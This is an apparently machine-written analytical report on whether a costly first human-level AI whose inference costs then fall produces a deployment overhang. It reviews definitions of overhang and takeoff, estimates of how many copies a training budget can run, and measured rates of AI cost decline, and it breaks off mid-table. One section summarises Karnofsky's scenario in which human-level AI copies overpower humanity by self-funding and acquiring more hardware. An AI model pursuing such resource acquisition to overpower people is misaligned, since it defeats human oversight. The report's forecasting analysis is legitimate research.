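# Whether falling inference costs after a costly first human-level AI create a deployment overhang

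## The question and its terms

AI forecasters have argued for years about takeoff, meaning how quickly and abruptly the world will change once AI systems can do the work of skilled people. Part of the argument is about running costs. Suppose a company finishes an AI system that matches a skilled software engineer, but running it costs ten times the engineer's wage. Hardly any employers would replace an engineer with it. Over the next year, chips improve and the company finds cheaper ways to run the system, until the same work costs a tenth of the wage.

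The expensive year may have given the world time to adjust, or it may only have delayed a sudden change. On the first reading, officials could watch demonstrations, safety researchers could study a working system, and employers and workers could see what was coming, while too few copies were running to change much. On the second, most people had no reason to prepare because so few copies were running, and when the cost came down the change was as sudden as it would have been a year earlier had the system been cheap from the start.

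People who hold these opposite readings can agree on every price in the scenario but disagree about what happens as the system goes from expensive to cheap: how fast the cost falls, how many copies the available chips can run at each stage, what employers do as the cost nears the wage, and whether a small number of expensive AI researchers can make the cost fall faster.

### What it costs to run a model

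A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers until the model performs well. It takes a vast number of chips, and the developer pays for it once. Inference means running the trained model to answer a request, which uses chip time and electricity every time. The inference cost is the cost of running a trained model on a task.

For several years developers improved their models mainly by spending more on training. In September 2024 OpenAI announced a model called o1, with a chart showing that its score on a hard mathematics exam rose both when the company used more computation for additional training and when it let the model compute for longer on each problem. Using more computation per task to get better results is called inference scaling. Drawing on earlier work by the research institute Epoch AI, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) estimates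 that ten times as much inference computation can improve performance roughly as much as three to ten times as much pre-training (the first and traditionally largest stage of training), though the gains often level off after a few such tenfold steps. An earlier version of the essay, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), gives a rule of thumb that each tenfold step in inference counts for 0.7 of a tenfold step in pre-training. By that rule, a hundredfold increase in inference is worth about a 25-fold increase in pre-training.

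A larger model costs more on every request, whereas a developer can limit extra inference to the tasks that need it, spending perhaps a thousand times the usual amount on a deep mathematics problem and the usual amount on an easy question. But any ability gained from inference scaling has to be paid for again with each use, which is why Ord thinks the first human-level systems could cost more than the people they match.

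Developers can also reduce inference costs afterwards, for example through distillation, which means training a cheaper model to reproduce the outputs of a more expensive one. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go. Its developers combined a model with a compute-intensive search through possible moves, then trained the model to predict what the combination would choose. The new model played a little worse than the combination but better than the old model alone.

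Comparing the cost of inference with a wage requires a common unit. A human-equivalent is the amount of running AI that does as much work as one skilled person working normal hours. How many human-equivalents one running copy, or instance, provides depends on its speed and hours. An instance that runs nonstop at human speed works 168 hours a week, compared with a person's 40, so it counts as 4.2 human-equivalents. One that runs nonstop at a quarter of human speed counts as about one. Using this unit also avoids having to decide whether heavy inference means fewer copies or slower ones, since, as Ord points out, running a hundredth as many copies reduces the work done per day by as much as running the copies a hundred times slower.

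The cost ratio is the cost of having AI do a piece of work divided by the cost of having a person do it. If an engineer costs $100 an hour and a job takes ten hours, the human cost is $1,000. An AI cost of $10,000 then gives a ratio of 10, and an AI cost of $100 gives a ratio of 0.1. The AI cost should include failed attempts and the time of anyone who has to check the work. Cost parity is a ratio of 1. If the cost in the opening example fell by the same percentage every month, the system would reach parity after six months. With a budget equal to the wages of 100 engineers, a firm could buy AI work equivalent to that of 10 engineers at the start of the year and 1,000 at the end, without any improvement in what the AI can do.

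The scarce period runs from the first human-level AI until it is cheap enough to run in very large numbers. Cost parity with human workers need not end this period, because a system might cost less than an engineer's wage while the world still lacks the chips to run more than a few thousand instances.

### Several things called an overhang

The word "overhang" causes much of the confusion in this subject. In *Hardware overhang*, the research group AI Impacts uses the phrase for a situation in which enough computers to run many powerful AI systems already exist when developers finish the software for the first one. The owners can switch their machines to the new software, so there are probably a great many powerful systems soon after the first. AI Impacts also describes the alternative, in which the software comes before the hardware to run it has become cheap, so the first powerful AI is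 very expensive and remains rare.

Both cases describe only the moment when developers finish the software, so they leave open how long a rare system stays rare. Suppose the first system is rare because each instance needs many chips. If its developers learn to run it on a hundredth of the computation, the chips that ran a thousand instances can run a hundred thousand. A world that started in the expensive case would then have the surplus of the cheap one, so AI Impacts' two alternatives may turn out to be successive stages of the same history.

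Stein-Perlman (2023), in *Taboo "compute overhang"*, reported that researchers were using several different definitions of "compute overhang" and "hardware overhang". His friends also gave differing answers when he asked them what "hardware overhang" meant. A plurality said it meant that sufficient hardware for human-level AI already exists, a notion he thought useless. As a reply under the post explains, very little hardware would be enough with good enough methods, so a claim about hardware is meaningful only relative to a given state of the algorithms. Stein-Perlman suggested a standard definition under which an overhang exists to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs.

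That last sense matters for a different debate. *Cruxes for overhang*, also published by AI Impacts in 2023, discusses the worry that if a government caps the computation in training runs and later lifts the cap, developers will race back to where they would have been. Such an overhang is measured in training computation, so even knowing its exact size would not tell us how many copies of a finished model the world can run. A commenter there objected that people who talk about overhang often have inference in mind, and guessed that GPT-4 took about 10,000 processors to train but only about eight to run. Under the earlier post, another commenter wanted to distinguish the overhang before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) from the one after it. The later overhang would be how much more intelligence better algorithms could get out of the computation that produced the first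 AGI.

Stein-Perlman advised avoiding the term or defining it on each use. A deployment overhang exists when many more instances of a capable AI could be put to work almost immediately than are working now. Unlike a hardware overhang, it can appear at any time. For example, it could appear a year or two after the first human-level system, when a developer finishes distilling an expensive model into a cheap one.

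A falling cost creates a deployment overhang only if the number of affordable instances grows faster than the number working. This happens when the cost drops in one large step or the owners of the chips hold back. If the cost ratio instead falls gradually from 10 to 0.1, and each month's newly affordable instances start work within that month, the number working stays close to the number that could work and no overhang builds up. The scarce period could therefore end with or without an overhang, and the size of the total fall in cost does not determine which.

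Anthropic and OpenAI use "overhang" in a different sense, to describe an adoption gap, which is the difference between what available AI can do and what people and firms use it for. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports a "deployment overhang", meaning that the company's models can handle more autonomy than they exercise when customers use them. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) uses "capability overhang" for the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them.

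An adoption gap can be wide even when AI is cheap and plentiful. A law firm that subscribes to an excellent model but uses it only to tidy up emails has an adoption gap, and giving the firm ten thousand more instances would not narrow it. Narrowing it would require changes in habits, software and trust, which generally take time. An adoption gap can also reduce a deployment overhang. If employers need years to reorganise before they can use more AI, a large number of affordable instances cannot go to work almost at once, and the overhang is smaller than the number of chips would suggest.

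### Fast and discontinuous

Writers on takeoff often conflate fast takeoff with discontinuous progress. A fast takeoff is a short time from roughly human-level AI to far greater capability or impact. Discontinuous progress is a sudden step far above the earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures the size of that step by how many years of past progress would have produced the same gain. On that measure, computer chess had a discontinuity of a little over five years in 2007. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* classifies discontinuities of at least 10 years as moderate and those of at least 100 years as large.

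The opening example shows that a change can be fast without being discontinuous. If the cost of a given piece of AI work had been falling tenfold a year for a long time and then fell a hundredfold in one year, that would be two years of progress in one, far below the threshold for even a moderate discontinuity. An engineer whose work cost a tenth as much as the machine's in January and ten times as much in December would still call the change fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous, in that no point is much higher than the point a millimetre away, but which one still would not want to ski down.

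Takeoff terms are easy to mix up because their definitions measure different things. Barnett (2020), in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, collected more than ten. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the time from roughly human-level AI to strong superintelligence, and calls a takeoff fast if this takes minutes, hours or days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses economic growth, and calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. Barnett prefers the word "continuous", for AI development roughly in line with an extrapolation of past progress, and Barnett's *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* first clarifies that continuous does not necessarily mean slow.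 *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead, because the takeoff people call slow might be over sooner.

### Human-level, one job at a time

"Human-level" has two problems as a marker for the start of the scarce period. The more familiar one is that machine skills are uneven. Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, pointed out that a machine with the full set of human skills would be far better than people at many of them, such as arithmetic. A system that is at least human-level in every respect would therefore not be the evenly matched competitor the term suggests.

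Grace also complained that people use "human-level AI" both for a machine that reproduces human cognitive behaviour at any cost and for one that does so at the price of a human. She wrote that the first could plausibly come years earlier, yet people often imagine the two arriving together, apparently because they lack separate words for them. AI Impacts' *Human-Level AI* (2014) treats human-level AI at any cost as relevant to how people will react to such a machine and whether it might acquire resources illicitly. It treats human-level AI at human cost, which is close to what cost parity means, as relevant to employment, economic growth and the ordinary commercial route to an intelligence explosion (AI improving AI in a fast loop).

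The difference affects how to read forecasts. The definition in AI Impacts' expert surveys of 2016 and 2022 requires machines to do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". Experts who answer that question are estimating a date no earlier than when machines match human workers on quality and cost in the last remaining task. A scarce period for most kinds of work could begin and end before that date without appearing in the survey results.

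AI Impacts concludes, on a page last updated in 2022, that it is hard to make useful inferences about how long the wait between the two milestones might be. It observes that few applications of AI cost more than ten times as much to run as a human, which would suggest a short wait. But it notes that some do cost more, and that an early system might also be much slower than a person.

Ord accepts that uneven skills complicate the idea of a human level, so he considers one job at a time. He asks whether the first AI system able to outperform people at a particular job costs more or less than the wage for that job. Answering this doesn't require deciding whether the system is human-level in general, and the answer is a cost ratio that can in principle be measured.

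It also replaces the single scarce period with many. Jobs differ in their wages and in how much computation a machine needs to do them well. Inference scaling widens the spread because it helps most where the work is long and methodical or where someone can check the answer. An AI translator might cost less than a human translator's wage as soon as it is good enough, in which case translation would have no scarce period, or at most one caused by a chip shortage. In the same year, an AI engineer might start at ten times a human engineer's wage. The workaround works less well when a job is a bundle of tasks and the AI is cheap at most of them but expensive or unreliable at the rest. An employer can then hand over part of the job long before any system can do all of it, and we have to compare the AI's cost with the wage for that part.

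## Why the first human-level AI could be plentiful at once or scarce at first

### The ingredient that arrives last

Whether the first human-level AI is plentiful or scarce may depend on whether the software or the chips come last. If the software comes last, enough chips to run many copies already exist, which AI Impacts calls a hardware overhang. The first system is expensive and rare if the software is ready before there are enough chips.

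This argument predates language models. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) is a technical roadmap for scanning a human brain and simulating it on a computer. That requires good enough scanners, enough neuroscience to interpret the scans, and enough computing power to run the emulation. If computing power came last, the first human emulation would run slowly on one of the world's largest machines, probably after years of work on emulated mice. If the neuroscience came last, computers would already be cheap, and the first emulated worker might soon have a million copies.

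Shulman and Sandberg's *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (2010) argues that the longer AI software takes to develop, the more computing power will be available to run it, so a late arrival could also be abrupt. The difficulty of writing the software is therefore not a reason to feel safe. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) also lists a hardware overhang among the factors that could make a takeoff fast.

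It is hard to say when hardware is ready for human-level AI, though, because better software needs less of it. Chess is a rare case where this effect has been measured. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 special-purpose chess chips, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) asked how little hardware a better program would have needed. He simulated 10,000 matches pitting Stockfish 8, a much later program, against slowed-down versions of itself and a series of older programs, then matched each speed to the computers of past years. Stockfish still played at Kasparov's rating of 2850 on a 100 MHz desktop processor from 1994, so a home computer could have matched the champion three years before Deep Blue beat him, if anyone had known how to program it. Hippke put the gap at slightly more than ten years of hardware progress at its widest,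 or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computation.

*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* repeated the exercise a year later, this time using measurements of how many positions per second Stockfish searches on real old computers. This newer estimate, which is probably more reliable, puts Stockfish at Kasparov's level on 1997 hardware. Ordinary PC programs running on the PCs of their time reached that level in about 2006.

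These results fit both possibilities. Champion-level chess needed a supercomputer in 1997 but only a home computer nine years later, after both programs and chips had improved, which looks like a long period of scarcity. But if Stockfish in 2021 had been the first strong chess program, strong chess AI could have been plentiful at once. Hippke lists a 1999 processor on which Stockfish searches 127,000 positions a second and a 2021 processor on which it searches about 71 million. The older processor would already have been enough to match Kasparov, and the newer one has the power of more than 500 of them.

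I would not carry the factor of 100 to 1,000 over to AI in general.

The savings are smaller on slow machines. Halving the computation lowered Stockfish's rating by only 14 points at the top of the range but by 335 at the bottom. Leela Chess Zero, which uses a neural network, as today's AI systems do, performed less well than Stockfish on old hardware, and some old computers may be unable to run a large network at all.

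### What a training budget can run

Modern AI also blurs the distinction between software coming first and chips coming first, because developers use the chips to make the software and can run it on the same chips once training ends. According to Epoch AI, companies commonly train frontier models on tens of thousands of graphics processors (GPUs), while each running copy needs only a few dozen. The chips used for training therefore give a rough lower limit on the hardware available to run the model, an amount the older argument left open.

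Language models read and write in tokens, which are pieces of text averaging about three-quarters of a word. To generate one token, the computer does about two arithmetic operations for each of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Training on one token takes those two operations and about four more, because the computer also has to work backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change. *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* (2023) uses this to compare the two costs. For a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

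- training takes about 6 × N × D operations
- generating one token takes about 2 × N operations
- the computation used for training could therefore generate 6ND / 2N = 3D tokens.

The number of tokens a developer can generate with the computation used for training depends on the amount of training data, not the size of the model. A model with ten times the parameters takes ten times as much computation to run, but also ten times as much to train on the same data. Developers usually increase parameters and data together, so a training run with 100 times the computation uses about ten times the data, and that much computation can generate ten times as many tokens. By this estimate, the more computation a model takes to train, the more copies its developer can run afterwards.

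Ord gives 10^13 tokens as a typical amount of training data for a GPT-4-level model. The training budget could then generate 3 × 10^13 tokens. Suppose the model needs ten tokens to do what a person does in one second of work. A working year of 2,000 hours has 7.2 million seconds, so a year's work takes 7.2 × 10^7 tokens, and the budget is enough for about 417,000 worker-years.

If the same model has to generate 100 times as many tokens to do the job well, because it reasons at length, tries several approaches and checks its answers, the budget buys about 4,200 worker-years. The assumed token count could also be too high. Someone whose finished output is 5,000 tokens a day, 250 days a year, produces 1.25 million tokens a year. If a model could write all of that without any intermediate reasoning, the budget would buy 24 million worker-years. The chips, training data and quality of work are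 the same in all three cases, so the difference comes entirely from the number of tokens needed per unit of human work.

Other assumptions matter less. If training took three months, the same chips can do that much computation again every three months, which turns the 417,000 worker-years into a standing workforce of about 1.7 million. Chips are generally less efficient at generating text than at training, because each conversation needs its own memory and tokens are generated one at a time. That could make the workforce several times smaller, although developers can recover some of the loss by using less precise arithmetic. Training after the first stage, pre-training, adds to the total computation. Ord cites a report that xAI used roughly as much computation on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for its Grok 4 model as on pre-training, which would double the number of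 tokens that the total training computation could generate.

### Hundreds of millions of copies, or a few thousand

The best-known large estimate comes from Karnofsky (2022), *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, which argues that AI systems no cleverer than people could still overpower humanity by outnumbering it. Using Ajeya Cotra's forecasting framework, Karnofsky assumed that the first human-level system arrives around 2036, takes 10^30 operations to train and needs 10^14 operations a second to run. The operations used in training would then be enough to run the system for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. Whoever trained it could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year each, which he compared to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware, and could research ways to run more copies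 on the same chips.

This is hundreds of times more than 417,000, even before we allow for copies that work around the clock. The difference comes mostly from the amount of training data. At ten tokens a second, 10^14 operations a second is enough to run a model with 5 × 10^12 parameters. Training such a model with 10^30 operations would use about 3 × 10^16 tokens, over 3,000 times the amount in the example. Ord cites an estimate that the unused text on the internet is only about 30 times what GPT-4's pre-training used. Karnofsky's system would therefore have to learn mostly from something other than existing text, such as repeated trial and error or data that AI systems generate. That is possible, but his population estimate depends on it, or on some other way for training to use vastly more computation than running the system.

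In *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, the pseudonymous forum author devrandom (2024) used figures from real hardware to estimate how many instances of a model its training cluster could run. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 24,000 GPUs, each of which can generate about 2,000 tokens a second with the finished model. If an instance needs 40 tokens a second, each GPU can run 50 instances and the cluster can run 1.2 million. The estimate assumes that similar ratios would hold for a human-level model. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, also expects that the resources used to train a model will be enough to run millions of instances of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

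Devrandom's figure of 50 instances per GPU differs from Epoch AI's few dozen GPUs per instance because they count different things. The chips that hold one copy of a large model can serve many conversations at once, and devrandom counts the conversations. His total is also higher than the training budget alone would suggest. At 2,000 tokens a second per GPU, the cluster would take only about eleven days to generate 3D tokens, or three times the 1.5 × 10^13 tokens used to train Llama 3, and the rest of the year's output is extra. A big cluster that trains a small model quickly has a lot of capacity left over, but a human-level model might be large enough to occupy the cluster for months.

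devrandom thought a million instances might amount to a superintelligence, since they could divide up tasks and copy anything one of them learned to all the others. Commenters were less sure. One pointed out that the world already has eight billion human intelligences, and another that identical copies might share the same blind spots. These objections concern what a large population could do. They leave its size alone.

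Ord calculates that if a developer reaches a given ability through inference scaling, using 100 times more computation at deployment, the new model can immediately take on only 1% as many tasks as an equally capable model that got there through pre-training. He regards the number of copies as a key parameter because it affects how much the world changes on the day a model is ready. Cost also matters, because a system that costs much less than human labour earns large profits from the start, which its owner can spend on chips for more copies. This cycle can't start through ordinary commercial work if the system costs more than human labour.

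Under his rule of thumb, a tenfold step in inference is worth 0.7 of a tenfold step in pre-training. Suppose a model needs the equivalent of one more tenfold step in pre-training to become human-level. If the improvement comes from pre-training, the model gets about three times as many parameters and three times as much data. Each copy takes three times as much computation to run, but the developer has ten times as much computation from training and can run about three times as many copies. If the improvement comes from inference, each task takes about 27 times as much computation and the developer has no more of it, so the number of copies falls by a factor of 27. The first population is therefore about 85 times smaller on the second route. The calculation shouldn't be pushed very far, since Epoch AI finds that training and inference can typically be traded only over a few orders of magnitude.

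Ryan Kidd, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point in January 2025 with Karnofsky's scenario in mind. He found it much less plausible that a swarm of the first human-level systems would outmanoeuvre humanity if they cost as much to run as the most expensive setting of OpenAI's o3 model, which was about $3,000 a task at the time. He used "deployment overhang" for the danger that a model is expensive to train but so cheap to run that its developer can immediately deploy it to huge effect, and he was less worried about that than before. His definition is narrower than one that allows an overhang to appear at any time. His argument makes an overhang less likely when training ends, but it doesn't rule out one two years later.

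One reason to count human-equivalents instead of copies is that running many copies in parallel can be a way of spending more inference on a single problem. If a thousand copies each attempt a proof and a checker picks the best attempt, they could be described as a thousand mediocre mathematicians or as one good one who is expensive to run. If it takes all thousand to do one mathematician's work, they are one human-equivalent, however many instances the company is running.

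The first human-level system might be expensive to run. *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* estimated that the world could generate at least 23 million tokens a second with any model it could afford to train, far more than the number of human AI researchers. If one token were worth as much as a second of a researcher's thinking, AI would already be doing much more research than people do. So AI should first overtake human researchers while each token is still worth much less than that, by thinking for longer, splitting up tasks and generating many candidate solutions. devrandom similarly conceded that if a collective of weaker models can reach human level, it will do so earlier, at a higher hardware cost per instance and with a smaller overhang.

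On this view, the spare chips still exist, but people use them up to get human-level work sooner. Whoever is willing to spend the most per task will probably get there first, and the price of that first demonstration may be a poor guide to what the work will cost once models improve. The argument holds only if weaker models can make up for their weakness with quantity. The 2023 post acknowledges that without this assumption, human researchers might dominate until AI systems "get it" and then take over by a huge margin. Current inference methods often hit plateaus that no amount of extra computation can overcome, as Ord notes, so the assumption may well fail for some jobs.

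### When the extra computation goes into training

Ord's conclusion depends on developers spending the extra inference each time someone uses the model. They could instead spend it during training, to produce long worked answers and distill them into a model. If the distilled model does equally well without the long reasoning, developers pay for the heavy inference only once.

The ratio then moves the other way. Suppose the developer of the earlier model, which had a training budget of 417,000 worker-years, uses inference in this way to raise total training computation tenfold. If the finished model still needs only ten tokens per second of human work, the larger budget is enough for about 4.2 million worker-years. If the developer had instead kept the original training budget and the model needed 100 times as many tokens per task, the budget would have been enough for 4,200. Inference scaling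 can therefore make the first population larger if the computation is used before release, or smaller if it is used afterward.

Ord expects developers to do both. When he revised his essay in October 2025, the evidence on training was mixed. There were reports that OpenAI might have trained o3 on data from many runs of its predecessor o1, but heavy spending on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 did not seem to have improved its performance much. He called the Grok 4 result inconclusive support for assuming that most gains would come from computation at deployment. His scenario for scarce AI also assumes that pre-trained models stand still or improve slowly. The February version of the essay held them at roughly the level of GPT-4, and the October version raised that to roughly the level of GPT-5. As these models improve, less of the remaining progress to human level has to come from expensive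 reasoning.

Using the inference in training also removes much of the warning that a period of scarcity might give. If the expensive system exists only inside a company, as a step towards a cheaper one, people outside may not know how capable it is. Ord expects less regulatory attention in that case, and a more abrupt shock when the company deploys the finished model.

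## What frontier AI costs compared with people, and how fast that cost falls

The length of a scarce period depends on how much an AI system costs relative to a person when it first manages a job, and on how fast that ratio then falls. A system that initially costs ten times the human wage and becomes ten times cheaper every year reaches parity in a year. If its cost falls by only 40% a year, parity takes four and a half years. Published rates of decline range from below 40% a year to several hundredfold a year, and researchers also disagree about the starting ratio.

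### An hourly rate for AI

The most direct evidence on the starting cost ratio comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. These are models that work through a task in many steps, such as editing files and running programs. METR gives agents software tasks and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. An agent's time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in ten minutes.

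Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) calculates the hourly cost of an AI agent's work. It divides the cost of running a model on a task at the model's time horizon by the length of the task. A model that uses $60 of computation on a two-hour task therefore costs $30 an hour, which can be compared with a wage.

Ord couldn't calculate this rate from METR's total spending, because METR wants to know the best a model can do regardless of cost, so it lets the model continue until its performance stops improving, and sometimes well beyond that. He instead used a chart from METR's evaluation of GPT-5 that shows how each model's time horizon grows as spending increases. The line for people is nearly straight, because an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. The models' curves rise steeply and then flatten. Ord looked for the point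 on each curve where an hour of work costs least, which he calls the sweet spot.

The human engineers in the chart cost about $120 an hour at their cheapest. OpenAI's o3 cost $40 an hour at its cheapest, while xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost 40 cents. The rates were much higher near the limit of what each model could do. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour where its curve began to level off. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks, about a tenth of the human rate, but $120 on two-hour tasks, the same as the human rate. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour, almost three times the human rate.

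These ratios leave out the cost of failure. Suppose an employer gives GPT-5 a two-hour task and has an engineer do it if the model fails. The attempt costs $240, and half the time the employer pays another $240 for the engineer. The average cost is $360, which is 50% more than using the engineer from the start. On a 45-minute task with the same failure rate, the attempt costs about $10 and the engineer about $90, so the average is $55 and the employer saves money. Both calculations assume that someone can spot a failure at no cost.

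Some work needs a much higher success rate. In Tremlett and Ord (2026), *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, a commenter considered a model that succeeds at 70-minute tasks half the time, for $100 each. If the risk of failure is the same in every minute of a task, this model could do one-minute tasks 99% of the time, and Ord estimated that they would cost $1.43 each. An employer who needs that success rate would pay the same hourly rate, but could only use the model for tasks a seventieth as long. Ord warned that there was too little data to say how such costs would change, and pointed to a later analysis by Gus Hamilton in which the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. Hamilton's and METR's estimates of the length of tasks that models can do 99% of the time differ by a factor of 20.

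Ord's dollar figures are also uncertain. He was puzzled that OpenAI's models looked so much more expensive than Anthropic's and xAI's, and noticed that METR had been estimating their prices from those of an older OpenAI model. He thought the true prices might be several times lower. If o3 cost a third as much as the chart suggests, its hourly rate at full horizon would be about $117, just below the engineer's. The chart is stronger evidence that hourly rates climb steeply as models near their limits than that any of these models costs more than a person.

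### Larger tasks or heavier spending

Ord also argued that the hourly rate was rising as AI improved. In his sample, models with longer time horizons tended to have higher hourly rates, both at their sweet spots and near their limits. He concluded that METR's trend of growing time horizons came partly from unsustainable spending on inference, and that practical uses would fall further behind that trend.

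By contrast, a 2026 analysis by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found no rise in the ratio of AI to human cost at the frontier. It also found that the length of tasks AI could complete doubled about every three months, even when spending was capped at 1/32 of the human cost. For an engineer who costs $120 an hour, that cap would be $3.75 for each hour the task would take the engineer.

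Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, distinguishes two reasons why the bill for a task can grow. The model may be doing a larger task, which a person would also charge more to do, or it may be using more computation relative to what a person would cost. Suppose an engineer costs $120 an hour and a model does one-hour tasks for $6, a cost ratio of 0.05. If the model's successor does eight-hour tasks for $48, the bill is eight times larger but the ratio is still 0.05. If the successor needs $480, the ratio rises to 0.5, and another tenfold increase would make the model five times as expensive as the engineer. Developers could repeat the first kind of improvement for as long as the models keep getting better, but the second kind soon becomes too expensive to use.

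Ord divides cost by the length of the task, so he has already allowed for larger tasks. The two sides disagree partly because they measure cost at different points on the curve of time horizon against spending. To compare the models near their limits, Ord used the point where spending 10% more lengthens the time horizon by only 1%. Work at that point will look expensive, because every curve flattens and the last bit of performance costs the most. With a spending cap, cost is measured on a much cheaper part of the curve. If a new model doubled the length of the tasks it could do at $3.75 an hour, and also let someone spend $200 an hour to get a little further, Ord's method would record the $200 and the capped method would record the doubling.

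This doesn't explain away Redwood's finding that the ratio at the frontier hasn't risen. On that point Ord's evidence is weaker. He had a handful of models, some with estimated prices, and he said the hourly rate still needed to be plotted against release date. In Tremlett and Ord, he described his findings as weak evidence of a noisy trend. He added that rapidly rising costs might not show up on a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) that ignores cost, so longer time horizons alone wouldn't prove him wrong.

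The first AI to do a job will probably be working near the flat end of its curve, where more spending adds little, while most employers will wait until a model can do the job at a low hourly rate. The scarce period is therefore roughly the time it takes performance under the cap to reach the level first achieved without it. For example, if the best model can do eight-hour tasks with unlimited spending but only two-hour tasks under the cap, the capped length has to double twice, which takes six months at Redwood's rate.

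METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a way to score the result. An engineer's job is often less clearly defined, and the engineer spends much of the time working out what the task is. A model that lacks the engineer's knowledge of the company may try many wrong approaches, so its costs could rise faster than the length of the job.

In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which led its index of AI capabilities. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Comparing the cost of AI with the cost of a person makes little sense for a job that AI can't yet do at any price, so we can only guess at the starting ratio from the parts of the job it can do.

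### How fast the same result gets cheaper

Two months after Ord's essay, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that the expense might not last. Ord compared only models that were among the best available when they came out, so his comparison couldn't show how much cheaper the same ability became afterwards. Epoch estimated that the cost of a given level of capability falls "very roughly" 5–10x per year. If the first AI able to copy the web interface of a complex economic model costs $50,000 to use for the job, the same job would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years at the faster rate. At the slower rate, it would cost $10,000 and then $2,000.

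Epoch used the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini model needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. Token use therefore fell almost ninefold, but GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

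Ord wrote that if the pattern in his data continued, people would need to wait for new abilities to become affordable. He didn't claim that the costs were permanent, so the two sides disagree mainly about how long the wait is, which depends on how fast costs fall.

Estimates of how fast the cost of frontier AI falls depend on whether they track the price of a token, the cost of reaching a score on a test, or the cost of finishing a piece of work. An early Epoch AI analysis took scores that earlier models had reached on six benchmarks and measured how the price per token fell among models able to match them. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Across all the scores, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The fastest falls were the most recent, so Epoch AI was cautious about whether they would last. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost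 of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) presented the same range and concluded that a new capability would quickly become much cheaper after it first appeared.

A lower token price saves less money if the model needs more tokens. A model that reasons at length might cost half as much per token as an older one but use ten times as many, making each answer five times as expensive. In its reply to Ord, Epoch acknowledged this weakness in its earlier analysis, along with the risk that developers had tuned their models to the tests.

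Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, dealt with the first problem by multiplying the price of tokens by the number each model used to complete a whole benchmark. Their data covered science questions, competition mathematics and software repairs from April 2024 to November 2025. Using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, they estimated that the cost of achieving a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, though their evidence on software was thin, with just 19 models. Including all the models nearly halved the estimated rate of decline.

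Over the same period, running frontier models became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. On the science questions, about half the improvement in scores coincided with higher spending. This makes Ord's and Epoch's findings easier to reconcile, since the cost of reaching a given level of performance can fall sharply even as the cost of running the best models rises. Each new ability may therefore go through its own period of scarcity.

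Epoch published a larger study, by Emberson and Roodman, in September 2026. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) explains that the study looks for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. The average cost fell 13-fold a year. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes that the researchers tracked costs only from 2023 and extrapolated the earlier years in their chart. At this rate, an AI that starts out costing ten times a worker's wage would match it in about 11 months. The AI that replaced the imagined engineer at the start of this report became a hundred times cheaper in one year, which is faster than the average.

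New abilities seem to get cheaper faster than old ones. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching the highest science scores fell 31-fold a year, compared with only 1.7-fold for the lowest. In Epoch's study, the cost of an ability fell by 66% a quarter at first but by only 32% a quarter two years later, according to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, neredeyse tarihteki tüm teknolojilerden daha hızlı ucuzluyor*, a Turkish news report. A tenfold fall takes about six months at the first rate and 18 months at the second. If the first human-level AI follows the same pattern, its cost will fall fastest just after it arrives, when it is scarcest.

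*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower fall. It collected 21,024 posted prices and estimated how the price per token changed for models of the same quality, with quality measured on a scale built from thousands of benchmark scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Other reasonable treatments of the data gave central estimates from 29% to 59%.

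| Source | What gets cheaper | Fall in a year | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cottier | A token from a model with a given score | 9- to 900-fold | 4 to 13 months |
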